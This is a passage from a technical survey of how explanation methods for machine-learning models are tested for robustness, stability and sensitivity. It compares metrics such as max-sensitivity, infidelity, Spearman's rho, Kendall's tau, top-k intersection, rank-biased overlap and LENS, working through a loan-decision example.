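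Fake-CAM scored 3.70 on this measure with random perturbations and 3.18 with adversarial ones, the worst of the nine methods in the test. However, Xu-Darme and colleagues tried a second constant map, CB-CAM, which is bright in the centre and dark elsewhere. It scored 0.61 and 1.42, close to FEM, a genuine method that scored 0.59 and 1.30.

The formula shows how a constant map can do so well. For an explanation with the same weights k everywhere, and a model f, the disagreement at the midpoint works out to

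|k · (y − x) − (f(y) − f(x))|

This is the gap between the change in output that the weights predict and the change that actually happens. If all the weights are 0, the gap is the change in the model's output, which is small wherever the model is fairly flat. Fake-CAM scored badly because its weights are large almost everywhere. Dividing them all by 1,000 would not change how the map looks once it is rescaled for display, but it would bring the score close to that of an all-zero map. The proposed score therefore gives Fake-CAM a bad result, but not constant explanations in general.

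A more common answer is to measure faithfulness separately and require both faithfulness and low sensitivity. Bhatt and colleagues ask for these and for low complexity, meaning that the explanation concentrates its weight on a few features. To measure faithfulness, they set groups of features to a neutral value and check whether the output changes most for the groups with the largest total weight. Yeh and colleagues instead measure it with infidelity, the average squared gap between the output changes an explanation predicts and the actual changes, and pair this with max-sensitivity. The pairing is still used; *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) computes both measures and Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation for the same explanations.

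A constant explanation should fail a faithfulness test, because the same weights cannot fit every applicant unless the model is linear. But Stassin and colleagues found no faithfulness metric that consistently ranked all three dummy methods poorly. One metric ranked their fixed map best or worst depending on the image dataset.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

Requiring faithfulness brings back the conflict with robustness, because a faithful explanation of an erratic model has to change with the model's behavior. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* reports relatively high sensitivity for Greedy-AS, a method it proposes, on images of handwritten digits. Greedy-AS is meant to reflect the model's decision boundary around an input, and the paper suggests that the sensitivity comes largely from the model.

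Yeh and colleagues argue that robustness and faithfulness can often improve together. They construct a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), which makes b look irrelevant, but raising b to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this increase correctly and hardly varies from point to point.

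Their experiments from 2019 mostly support the argument. On handwritten digits, averaging with SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, where they multiplied the gradient by the input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 but max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Averaging over too wide an area does harm. As they widened it on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

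So a method can be made somewhat less sensitive without becoming less faithful, but removing all of its sensitivity may make it less faithful. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity of the seven they tested (0.04) also had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). They also prove that an explanation much more sensitive than the model itself must have high infidelity somewhere nearby, so sensitivity is most suspicious when it exceeds the model's.

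*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the conflict as one between being faithful at a single point and faithful on average over a neighbourhood. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x) at x = 0 is 2, which correctly predicts the effect of a step of 0.0001. But a step of 0.1 raises the output by only about 0.1, so a constant slope of 1 is far more accurate for that step. An applicant planning to raise her income needs an explanation that is accurate for a step that large, and a tester who sets the neighbourhood's radius to match that step will find less conflict between the two requirements.

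The remaining option is to change the model. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. For gradient explanations, max-sensitivity fell from 2.32 on the first classifier to 0.21 on the second, and infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. Both scores were lower on the second classifier for all eight explanation methods tested. A bank could retrain its model this way, but an auditor has to explain the model that made the decision.

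## When do the same words mean something else?

The formulas of Yeh, Bhatt and Alvarez-Melis measure how much the explanation changes when a tester alters the input. Other authors use "sensitivity", "stability" and "robustness" for tests that alter something else, such as the random seed, the explanation method or the dataset. Some of these tests don't compare explanations, and in a few the tester hopes to see a change.

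### Sensitivity as a good quality

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) list sensitivity among the properties that every attribution method should have. Sensitivity(a) compares the input with a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image. If the two differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Under Sensitivity(b), a feature that has no effect on the model's output must get zero attribution. Neither condition involves neighbouring inputs, so a method can meet both and still have low explanation robustness.

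Gradient methods fail Sensitivity(a) wherever the model's output has levelled off. Suppose a bank's score rises with income up to some level and is flat above it. For an applicant well above that level, a small change in income doesn't affect the score, so the gradient gives income an attribution of 0, even though her score would be far lower if she earned nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this. For each feature, the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's values at the input and the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, so if only one feature differs, it receives the whole difference.

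Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to groups of features. A method satisfies their Sensitivity-n if, for every group of n features, the attributions add up to the change in output when someone removes the whole group by setting it to zero:

sum of the n attributions = S(x) − S(x with the n features set to 0)

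Here S is the model's output. They prove that none of the methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For example, if the output is a × b and both features equal 1, then removing a, b or both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires an attribution of 1 for each feature, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to add up to 1.

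Since no method passes for every n, Ancona and colleagues measure how close each one comes. They draw 100 random groups of each size and correlate the summed attributions with the changes in output. A high correlation is good, unlike a high max-sensitivity. Their test really measures faithfulness and closely resembles the faithfulness correlation that Bhatt and colleagues later paired with low sensitivity.

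*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses "sensitivity" to name a kind of explanation. A sensitivity is a rate, in units of output per unit of input, while an attribution is a contribution, in units of output. On this usage a gradient is not an attribution, although many authors call it one. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times her first investment plus 10 times her second. She has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so her next dollar should go into the second investment, but the attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of her predicted capital comes from the first.

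*A Note about* (2018) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues about another kind of sensitivity, in which the explanation should change when the network's learned weights change.

### Running the method again

"Stability" often means repeatability. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two scores for repeated runs of LIME on the same input and model. The Variables Stability Index measures how far the runs agree on which features to include, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures how far they agree on each feature's weight. If every run gave income the same weight, but some ranked debt second and others ranked age second, the first index would be low, although the second could still be high. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses both indices to look for the most stable LIME explanation that still fits the model well near the input. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes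 its own version of LIME as "more robust to instability issues", where both "robust" and "instability" refer only to repeatability.

In *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024) describe a measure of repeatability that they had earlier called stability and now prefer to call reliability. They repeat the explanation many times and compute a confidence interval for each feature's average weight. The interval extends 1.96σ/√c on either side of the average, where σ is the spread of the weight across runs and c is the number of runs. If σ is 0.05, the interval extends 0.031 on either side after 10 runs and 0.003 after 1,000. More runs narrow the interval but don't make any single run more predictable, and a loan applicant will normally see only one. Because the interval's width depends on the number of runs, the measure is useful for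 comparing methods only if they all have the same number.

For rule sets, Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, set a stricter standard, calling a method stable if it returns an identical rule set for the same model under every random seed. They found that earlier methods, which used decision-tree algorithms, could give different rules for the same network, so they replaced the tree algorithm with one based on linear programming. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, explain networks that classify molecules, and they score stability as the percentage consistency of the molecular fragments in the explanations across several runs. On a dataset about which molecules cause mutations, their method scored 66.67% and the two older methods 40% and 37.5%, so all three would fail an all-or-nothing standard like the one in *CGXplain*.

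Fixing LIME's random seed makes its explanations repeatable, but they still depend on the seed chosen. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, therefore treat the seed as one of the method's settings, or hyperparameters, like the number of samples. They write an explanation as A(f, x, H), where f is the model, x the input and H the settings, and measure how much A changes when only H does. They call this sensitivity, which overlaps with what the LIME papers call stability.

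For one photograph of a match, Bansal and colleagues tried three values of one setting in each of four methods and got 12 different heat maps. In a larger test with 1,735 photographs, many methods were highly sensitive to their settings. The accuracy of individual explanations varied, but average accuracy scores over the whole dataset did not reveal this sensitivity. The plain gradient has no settings, so it cannot be sensitive to them. However, it changed a great deal when they added noise to the photographs, unless the network had been trained to resist such noise.

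Some authors compare the quality of explanations across settings instead of the explanations themselves. An online catalogue of metrics by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists both approaches under robustness to hyperparameters. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) compares quality, for methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. It varies the methods' settings and records the effect on a quality score computed with 50 retrained models. Results from two settings could get the same score and still trace a prediction to different examples, so low sensitivity in this sense does not guarantee that the explanation stays the same.

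### Retraining the model or relearning the rules

Two networks that start from different random weights can learn to make much the same predictions from the same data. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require an explanation method to treat such networks alike. If D is a distance between models, d a distance between explanations, and X(f) the explanation of model f, their condition for two models f and g is

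if D(f, g) < ε, then d(X(f), X(g)) < δ

The tester chooses the limits ε and δ. The choice of D also matters, because two networks can give the same answers but rely on different features, and correct explanations of them must then differ. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs, but add that some cases may need a measure that also considers their architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a related requirement, implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every possible input must have identical attributions, whatever their internal weights.

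Agreement between models is also called "consistency". Gawantka and colleagues quote a definition that reserves "consistency" for comparisons between models and "stability" for comparisons between similar inputs. But they also report that Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" for identical inputs, so this term is ambiguous too.

In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) keep the model fixed and relearn only the rules that explain it. They draw 10 random samples from the training data, extract a rule set from each and compare all 45 pairs. For each pair, they divide the number of features that appear in both rule sets by the number that appear in either. If one set uses income, debt and age and the other uses income, debt and time in job, they share two of four features and score 0.5.

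This measures syntactic stability, or how similar the explanations themselves are. Ramon and colleagues contrast it with semantic stability, which is often measured as the probability that two models learned from different samples give the same prediction. For rule sets, measuring semantic stability means comparing the labels the rules assign instead of the features they mention.

Semantic and syntactic stability can give opposite scores. Suppose that in a bank's data, the applicants with high incomes are exactly those with low debts. The rules "approve if income is high, otherwise deny" and "approve if debt is low, otherwise deny" then give every applicant the same label but share no features, so their semantic stability is perfect and their syntactic stability is 0. The reverse happens with "deny if 25 or younger, otherwise approve" and "deny if over 25, otherwise approve". Both use only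 age, so their syntactic stability is perfect, but they give every applicant opposite labels.

Ramon and colleagues consider syntactic stability the more relevant kind for explanations. They are right about an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age, but someone who uses the rules only to predict the bank's next decision needs semantic stability. The example with the two age rules shows that counting shared features is a rather weak test of syntactic similarity, because it ignores thresholds and labels.

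### Revealing more features

Some explanations only list the features that matter. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) call such a list stable if the model's prediction from the listed features alone stays the same when any of the others are revealed. The explanation stays fixed, and only the prediction is checked for changes. They prove relaxed versions of this guarantee for models whose output changes slowly as features are removed, and they show how to smooth a classifier so that it has this property.

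Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that the earlier approach needs heavily smoothed classifiers and often gives overly conservative guarantees. Their alternative, soft stability, is the probability that revealing a random selection of further features leaves the prediction unchanged. It requires less smoothing, so the classifier loses less accuracy, and it works with any attribution method.

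Suppose a bank's letter names income and debt as the reasons for a refusal and leaves out four other features. There are 15 ways to reveal one or more of the four. If only one of those 15 turns the refusal into an approval, the strict guarantee fails, but soft stability remains high. Jin and colleagues say that soft stability measures the robustness of explanation methods, but it differs from explanation robustness. Two nearly identical applicants could get letters that name quite different features, and both letters could still have high soft stability.

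### Comparing methods and moving to new data

Schuster and Boge use "explanatory robustness" for agreement between different explanation methods. Two methods with the same goal should give nearly the same explanation of the same prediction:

d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

Here z is an input with its prediction, X and Y are the two methods' explanations, and φ converts one format into the other, for example SHAP values into a heat map. The argument, which comes from the philosophy of science, is that if several methods with different weaknesses give the same result, the result is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

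Agreement between methods is therefore stronger evidence the more the methods differ. Ancona and colleagues show that a method called ε-LRP gives the same attributions as multiplying the gradient by the input if the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs. The two methods must agree on such a network, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

Disagreement between two methods also doesn't prove that one is mistaken. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two features, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit, because raising the second above 3 would not increase the output. A method based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, gives each feature half, because the output would be 0 if either feature were 0. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one answer to the other seems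 somewhat subjective. Both answers change only gradually when the inputs do, so each method has good explanation robustness here, even though the two disagree and therefore lack explanatory robustness.

One of two requirements that Schuster and Boge add is that methods should not agree where they ought to differ, for example about two very different models. Bansal and colleagues found a case where a method made the maps of two different networks more alike. They compared heat maps for an ordinary network with gradient maps for a network trained to resist noise. With plain gradients for both, the average similarity was 0.239, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they used a method that removes noise from the ordinary network's maps, the similarity rose to 0.377, though the two networks were as different as before.

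Each method must also be robust on its own before its agreement with others counts. Schuster and Boge call this "explanation method robustness". It includes the usual condition that similar inputs should have similar explanations, but also requires different explanations for clearly different inputs or models. A method that always gives the same explanation meets only the first condition.

Lakkaraju and colleagues call an explanation "robust" if it still matches the model after the data change. If a bank's model approves applicants with low debt, the rule "approve if income is high" matches it as long as high income and low debt always go together. The bank then expands to a region where the two are unrelated, and half the applicants have high incomes and half have low debts. The rule hasn't changed, but its fidelity, the share of the model's predictions it matches, falls from 100% to 50%.

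To guard against this, Lakkaraju and colleagues consider a set of shifts, each of which moves a few features by a limited amount across the whole dataset. They then choose the explanation whose worst average error across these shifts is lowest. They first call explanations "unstable" if small changes to the input alter them and "not robust" if they fail on new data. Later they call the first problem a lack of "adversarial robustness" and the second a lack of "distributional robustness", so "robust" on its own is ambiguous even within this paper.

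### One function, several verdicts

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that gradients fail their axiom. The function also shows how much the other meanings can differ. Like the bank's score that levels off, its output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. The input here is 2 and the baseline is 0.

The gradient at 2 is 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

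| Test at x = 2 | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity with radius 0.1 | 0 (best possible) | 0 (best possible) |
| Same answer on a second run | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity(a) with baseline 0 | Fails | Passes |
| Attribution if the user moves the baseline from 0 to 1.5 | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

The gradient has perfect explanation robustness and repeatability but fails the sensitivity axiom. Integrated gradients passes all three tests, but its result depends on a baseline the user must choose. The two methods give contradictory results about whether x matters, so they fail explanatory robustness.

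When the input moves to 0.99, a neighbourhood of radius 0.02 includes points on both sides of x = 1, where the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The gradient's max-sensitivity is now 1, while that of integrated gradients is 0.02. The gradient also now gives x a non-zero attribution, as Sensitivity(a) requires at this input, but it still fails the axiom, which must hold for every input.

### Which meaning does a paper use?

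A reader can find out which meaning an author intends by asking what the tester changed, what she compared afterwards, and whether she wanted it to change or stay the same.

| Term | What changes | What the tester looks at | Desired result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity(a) | One feature, compared with a baseline | That feature's attribution | Not zero if the prediction differs | Sundararajan and colleagues |
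| Sensitivity-n | n features set to zero | The model's output | Changes by the sum of their attributions | Ancona and colleagues |
| Sensitivity to hyperparameters | The method's settings | The explanation | Stays the same | Bansal and colleagues |
| Stability of LIME | The random samples | Chosen features and their weights | Stay the same | *Statistical stability indices for LIME* |
| Stability of a rule set | The random seed | The rules | Stay identical | Hemker and colleagues |
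| Syntactic stability | The sample behind the rules | Features in the rules | Overlap | Ramon and colleagues |
| Semantic stability | The training sample | Predictions | Agree | Ramon and colleagues |
| Stability guarantee | Hidden features revealed | The model's prediction | Always stays the same | Xue and colleagues |
| Soft stability | A random selection of hidden features revealed | The model's prediction | Very probably stays the same | Jin and colleagues |
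| Explanation method robustness, for models | The model | The explanation | Similar for similar models, different for different ones | Schuster and Boge |
| Explanatory robustness | The explanation method | The explanation | Stays the same | Schuster and Boge |
| Distributional robustness | The data | The explanation's fidelity | Stays high | Lakkaraju and colleagues |

"LIME is unstable" may mean that LIME gives different explanations when run twice on the same application, or that it gives different explanations for two similar applications. The description of the experiment usually shows which meaning applies. A list of seeds suggests repeatability, while a perturbation radius suggests explanation robustness.

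## How do rank correlation and top-k intersection compare explanations?

Rank correlation and top-k intersection use only the order of the features by importance and ignore the size of their weights. Rank correlation compares the whole order. Top-k intersection counts how many features are among the k most important in both explanations. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses rank correlation because explanation methods rank every feature, and top-k intersection because in many settings only the most important features help to explain the prediction.

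In the loan example, D is three times A, so the two have the same order and any measure of this type treats them as identical. B and C do change the order:

| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Existing debt | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Loan amount | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Age | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Number of earlier loans | 6 | 4 | 6 |

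### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between a feature's ranks in the two explanations. With n features,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ equals 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed, and it averages 0 for unrelated orders. In B, four features move two places each, so the sum of d² is 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.543. In C, two features move one place each, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 0.943.

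Kendall's tau uses pairs of features. A pair agrees if both explanations put the same feature ahead, and otherwise it is reversed:

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / (all pairs)

Six features form 15 pairs. B reverses four of them, because loan amount and time in job were ahead of age and earlier loans and are now behind them, so τ = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.467. C reverses only income and debt, so τ = 13/15 = 0.867. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 73% for B and 93% for C. D has ρ = 1 and τ = 1.

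Both measures put B much further from A than they put C, even though only C changes the applicant's main reason. Swapping first and second place affects each measure exactly as much as swapping fifth and sixth, so the result depends only on how many features move and how far. The four minor features of A together carry less weight than income alone, but they make up four of the six features being ranked.

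A change at the top lowers ρ and τ even less when there are more features. With 20 features, swapping the top two leaves ρ at 0.998 and τ at 0.989. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) warns that two explanations can be highly similar over all features and still have entirely different top features. For example, if the ten most important of 1,000 features trade places with the next ten, the two top-ten lists have nothing in common, but ρ is 0.99999 and τ is 0.9996.

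ρ and τ usually rise and fall together, but ρ squares the differences in rank and so penalises long moves more. For example, an explanation of an application might rank six features. In the explanation of one near-copy, first place swaps with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth. In another, the fourth feature moves to first place and pushes three others down by one. Each change reverses three pairs, so τ is 0.6 for both, but ρ is 0.829 for the three swaps and 0.657 for the move from fourth to first.

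Spearman's footrule adds up the absolute differences in rank without squaring them. It is a distance, so 0 means the same order, and the largest possible value for six features is 18. It gives 8 for B, 2 for C, and 6 for both the small swaps and the jump. When a method returns only a short list, a feature missing from one list has no rank there. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), which compares several ranking measures on text models, mentions a penalty for such features but describes it as unnecessary because the lists often differ in only a few features.

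### Top-k intersection and its three forms

Let S be the set of the k most important features in the original explanation, and T the set of the k most important features after the perturbation. Testers report the overlap as a count, |S ∩ T|, as a share, |S ∩ T|/k, or as a Jaccard index, |S ∩ T|/|S ∪ T|, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| k | B: count | B: share | B: Jaccard | C: count | C: share | C: Jaccard |
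|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 1, B has the best possible score and C the worst. At k = 2, both explanations appear unchanged, because top-k intersection ignores order within the top set. At k = 3, C scores higher than B, because age has replaced loan amount in B's top three.

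Chen and colleagues call this share precision at k, a term from search engine research, where it means the share of the first k results that are relevant. Here, the original top features take the place of the relevant results.

The Jaccard index is lower than the share of top features that two explanations have in common, unless the two sets are identical or have nothing in common. If the share is s, the index is s/(2 − s), so a share of 0.6 becomes 0.43. Both measures rank any two single comparisons the same way, but their averages can rank methods differently. Suppose one method keeps all its top features on one input and none on another, while a second method keeps 60% on both. The second method has the higher average share (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the higher average Jaccard index (0.5 against 0.43).

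Chen and colleagues chose top-k intersection because people can take in only a few features at a time. They compare two perturbed explanations of the same table row with the original explanation. The one with the smaller distance to the original keeps only two of its top three features, while the other keeps all three. In an image example, the closer explanation keeps 36% of the original's top 50 pixels and the other keeps 92%.

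Their experiments also show that a search for the worst perturbation should use the same measure as the final score. They ran two attacks, one to push features out of the top k and one to increase the squared distance between the explanations, and scored both by precision at k. For an ordinary network on ADHD, a dataset of graphs, the ranking attack left 45.5% of the top 50 features in place and the distance attack left 81.1%. For the top eight features on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, the figures were 84.2% and 99.7%, so a tester who used only the distance attack would have thought the explanations almost perfectly robust. There was almost no gap on a third dataset, Adult, where both attacks left about 88% in place.

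### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap avoids choosing a single k by comparing the lists at every depth and giving the shallower depths more weight. If overlap(d) is the share of features that the two top-d lists have in common,

RBO = (1 − p) × [overlap(1) + p × overlap(2) + p² × overlap(3) + …]

The tester chooses p between 0 and 1. A small p concentrates the weight on the first few places, while a p near 1 spreads it down the list. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) states the reverse, that values near 1 give more weight to the top. This does not match the formula, in which the weight on the first place alone is 1 − p, which falls as p rises.

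The formula is meant for endless lists, and on a short list the weights add up to less than 1. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015), which ranks people instead of features, stops the sum at the end of the list and uses p = 0.85. With six features, that version would give two identical explanations a score of 0.62. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023) adds a term that assigns the missing weight to the overlap at the final depth, so identical lists score 1.

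With that correction and p = 0.5, B scores 0.921 and C scores 0.5, whereas rho and tau rank C above B. With p = 0.9 the scores are 0.923 and 0.900, so the penalty for a change of main reason depends heavily on p. Average overlap, a related measure, gives every depth the same weight and scores the two almost equally, at 0.828 for B and 0.833 for C.

### Signs, ties and the choice of k

Before ranking the features, a tester has to decide whether to keep the signs of the weights. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values, as do most of the recent studies, but Chen and colleagues rank by signed weights. Suppose the weight of existing debt changes from −0.30 to 0.30, so that a reason against the prediction becomes a reason for it. In a ranking by absolute value, debt keeps its place and the explanation appears unchanged. A signed ranking would show the change, because debt would rise from the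 bottom of the list to near the top. But a signed ranking always puts the strongest reason against a prediction last, so a top-k list would leave it out.

Ties are a problem when an explanation gives most features a weight of zero. The mortality study prefers rank-biased overlap to Kendall's tau partly because many of its features have zero importance and end up in random order. Suppose an explanation gives weight to ten features out of 100 and a perturbation leaves every weight unchanged. If the software orders the 90 zeros at random each time, τ will average about 0.19 and ρ about 0.27, although the two explanations are identical.

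A formula for τ that leaves tied pairs out of the numerator but not the denominator can also score identical explanations below 1. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, keep only LIME's ten largest weights, and one of their datasets has 16 features. If the other six weights are treated as zeros, 15 of the 120 pairs are ties. Their printed formula would then give 0.875 for two identical explanations, because it divides by all 120 pairs. SciPy, the software library they use, corrects for ties by default, so their results should not be affected, but someone who programmed the formula as printed would get lower scores.

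Near-zero weights cause the same trouble even without exact ties. Most pixels in a photograph may hardly matter, and a little noise is enough to reorder them. If the bottom 90% of pixels change places at random while the top 10% keep their exact order, τ and ρ again average about 0.19 and 0.27, but top-k intersection is 1 for any k within the top 10%. Near-ties can also affect top-k intersection when they fall at the boundary between places k and k + 1. The method of Conti and colleagues can help because it tests whether two features' weights are separable and can pick out a group of features clearly more prominent than the rest.

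The choice of k matters even without ties. Two unrelated rankings of n features share k/n of their top k on average, so a share of 0.5 is no better than chance for the top three of six features but far above chance for the top 50 of 784 pixels. When k equals n, the share is always 1. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) repeats its overlap analysis for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, so readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of k.

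Rank-biased overlap also needs care, because lists with a lower score may share more features. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) used it to compare two explanation methods and found a median of 0.77 over all features, 0.65 over the top five and 0.61 over the top three. The study takes 0.61 to mean that for more than half of the inputs, the methods shared only one of their top three features. Two lists of three that share only their first feature do have an average overlap of 0.61, since (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61. But the lists "income, debt, age" and "age, income, debt" share all three features and have an average overlap of only 0.5.

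### The study that spread both measures

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether a change too small to see could give an image a very different explanation without changing the network's label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 with a small network of their own. They explained the predictions with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes importance scores backwards through the network from the output to the pixels.

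The researchers limited how much any one pixel could change. As a baseline, they moved each pixel up or down at random by the full amount allowed. They compared this with deliberate attacks that reduced the importance of the original top pixels, moved the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible, or drew the heat map towards a chosen region. They divided each attribution's weights by their sum, so an attack could not succeed just by making all the weights larger or smaller.

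With random noise alone, at a budget of 8, the original and perturbed images had on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels in common for all three methods. The attacks on the top pixels and on the centre of mass were about equally effective, and both reduced top-1,000 intersection and Spearman's rho much further than noise did. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence didn't change significantly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, and the CIFAR-10 images were more robust than the larger ImageNet ones.

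The same two measures also work for explanations that rank training examples instead of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction, on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. After an attack with a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise changed the ranking much less, with an average rank correlation of 0.8 at a budget of about 10.

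They do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken, because a gradient correctly describes the network at both images. Neither rank correlation nor top-k intersection distinguishes a fault in the method from a real change in the model's behavior.

Their own results also show a weakness in the two measures. The attack on the centre of mass changed the heat maps more visibly than the attack on the top pixels, although the two attacks scored about the same on both measures. The distance the centre of mass moved matched people's impression of the change better than either measure. Random noise replaced more than 70% of the pixels in the top 1,000 but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heat maps.

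### When the important pixels move by one

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) argues that top-k intersection is the problem in such cases. If a heat map marks a thin vertical line and the line moves one pixel to the right, the two top-k sets share no pixels and the score is 0, although a person would see the same line. The paper reports that many later studies, including work on defences against these attacks, adopted the same measures from Ghorbani and colleagues.

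Their alternative, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), accepts near misses. It draws a square window around each top pixel, extending w pixels in every direction, and counts a pixel from one top set if it falls inside any window of the other:

w-LENS-prec@k = share of the original top k that lie within w pixels of a new top pixel

w-LENS-recall@k = share of the new top k that lie within w pixels of an original top pixel

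With w = 0, both reduce to top-k intersection. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues first replace each pixel's weight with the average over its window, then compute rho or tau. This smoothing raised both correlations on all four of the smaller image datasets they tested.

Allowing a tolerance of one or two pixels raises the scores greatly. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues left integrated gradients with a top-100 intersection of about 40%, but LENS-prec with a one-pixel tolerance was above 90%. In one photograph of a flower, top-1,000 intersection was 0.14, and a two-pixel tolerance raised it to 0.40 for recall and 0.62 for precision.

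Kamath and colleagues also propose a change to the explanation itself. Instead of the k highest pixels, which often crowd into one small region, they choose the highest pixel, exclude its neighbours, choose the highest remaining pixel, and continue until they have k of them. For the flower, LENS-recall with a two-pixel tolerance then rose to 0.95. They tested random noise on about 500 ImageNet photographs with a network called ResNet50, in an ordinary version and in one trained to withstand adversarial inputs:

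| Network | Explanation method | Top-k intersection | LENS-recall, 3 pixels | LENS-recall, 3 pixels, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain gradient | 0.383 | 0.788 | 0.829 |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 0.715 | 0.838 |
| Adversarially trained | Plain gradient | 0.173 | 0.725 | 0.800 |
| Adversarially trained | Integrated gradients | 0.195 | 0.734 | 0.858 |

The value of 0.264 agrees with the overlap of less than 30% that Ghorbani and colleagues found with a different network. The tolerance changes some comparisons as well as the general level of the scores. Adversarial training made integrated gradients less robust when measured by top-k intersection without the tolerance, but slightly more robust when measured with it.

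A tolerance also raises the score of unrelated heat maps, so these increases are less impressive than they look. In an ImageNet picture of 227 by 227 pixels, two maps with their top 1,000 pixels scattered at random would share about 2% of them, but about 61% would be within three pixels of a top pixel in the other map. Forcing the chosen pixels apart raises this further, because the areas around them overlap less and cover more of the picture. For the digits, with k = 100, randomly scattered maps would score about 68% with a tolerance of one pixel and 13% without it. Real heat maps are more clustered than this, so their chance level will differ. Still, a LENS score of 0.7 on ImageNet may not mean much unless the tester also reports the score for unrelated maps.

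Kamath and colleagues support their measure, LENS, with a survey in which people saw heat maps from before and after a perturbation, in random order. They report that 70.37% of the answers agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k intersection. They counted an answer for top-k intersection only if the person preferred the original map. They counted an answer for LENS if the person called the maps the same, preferred the perturbed map, or found the maps dissimilar but both relevant to the picture. Someone who had noticed a clear difference could therefore count as agreeing that little had changed.

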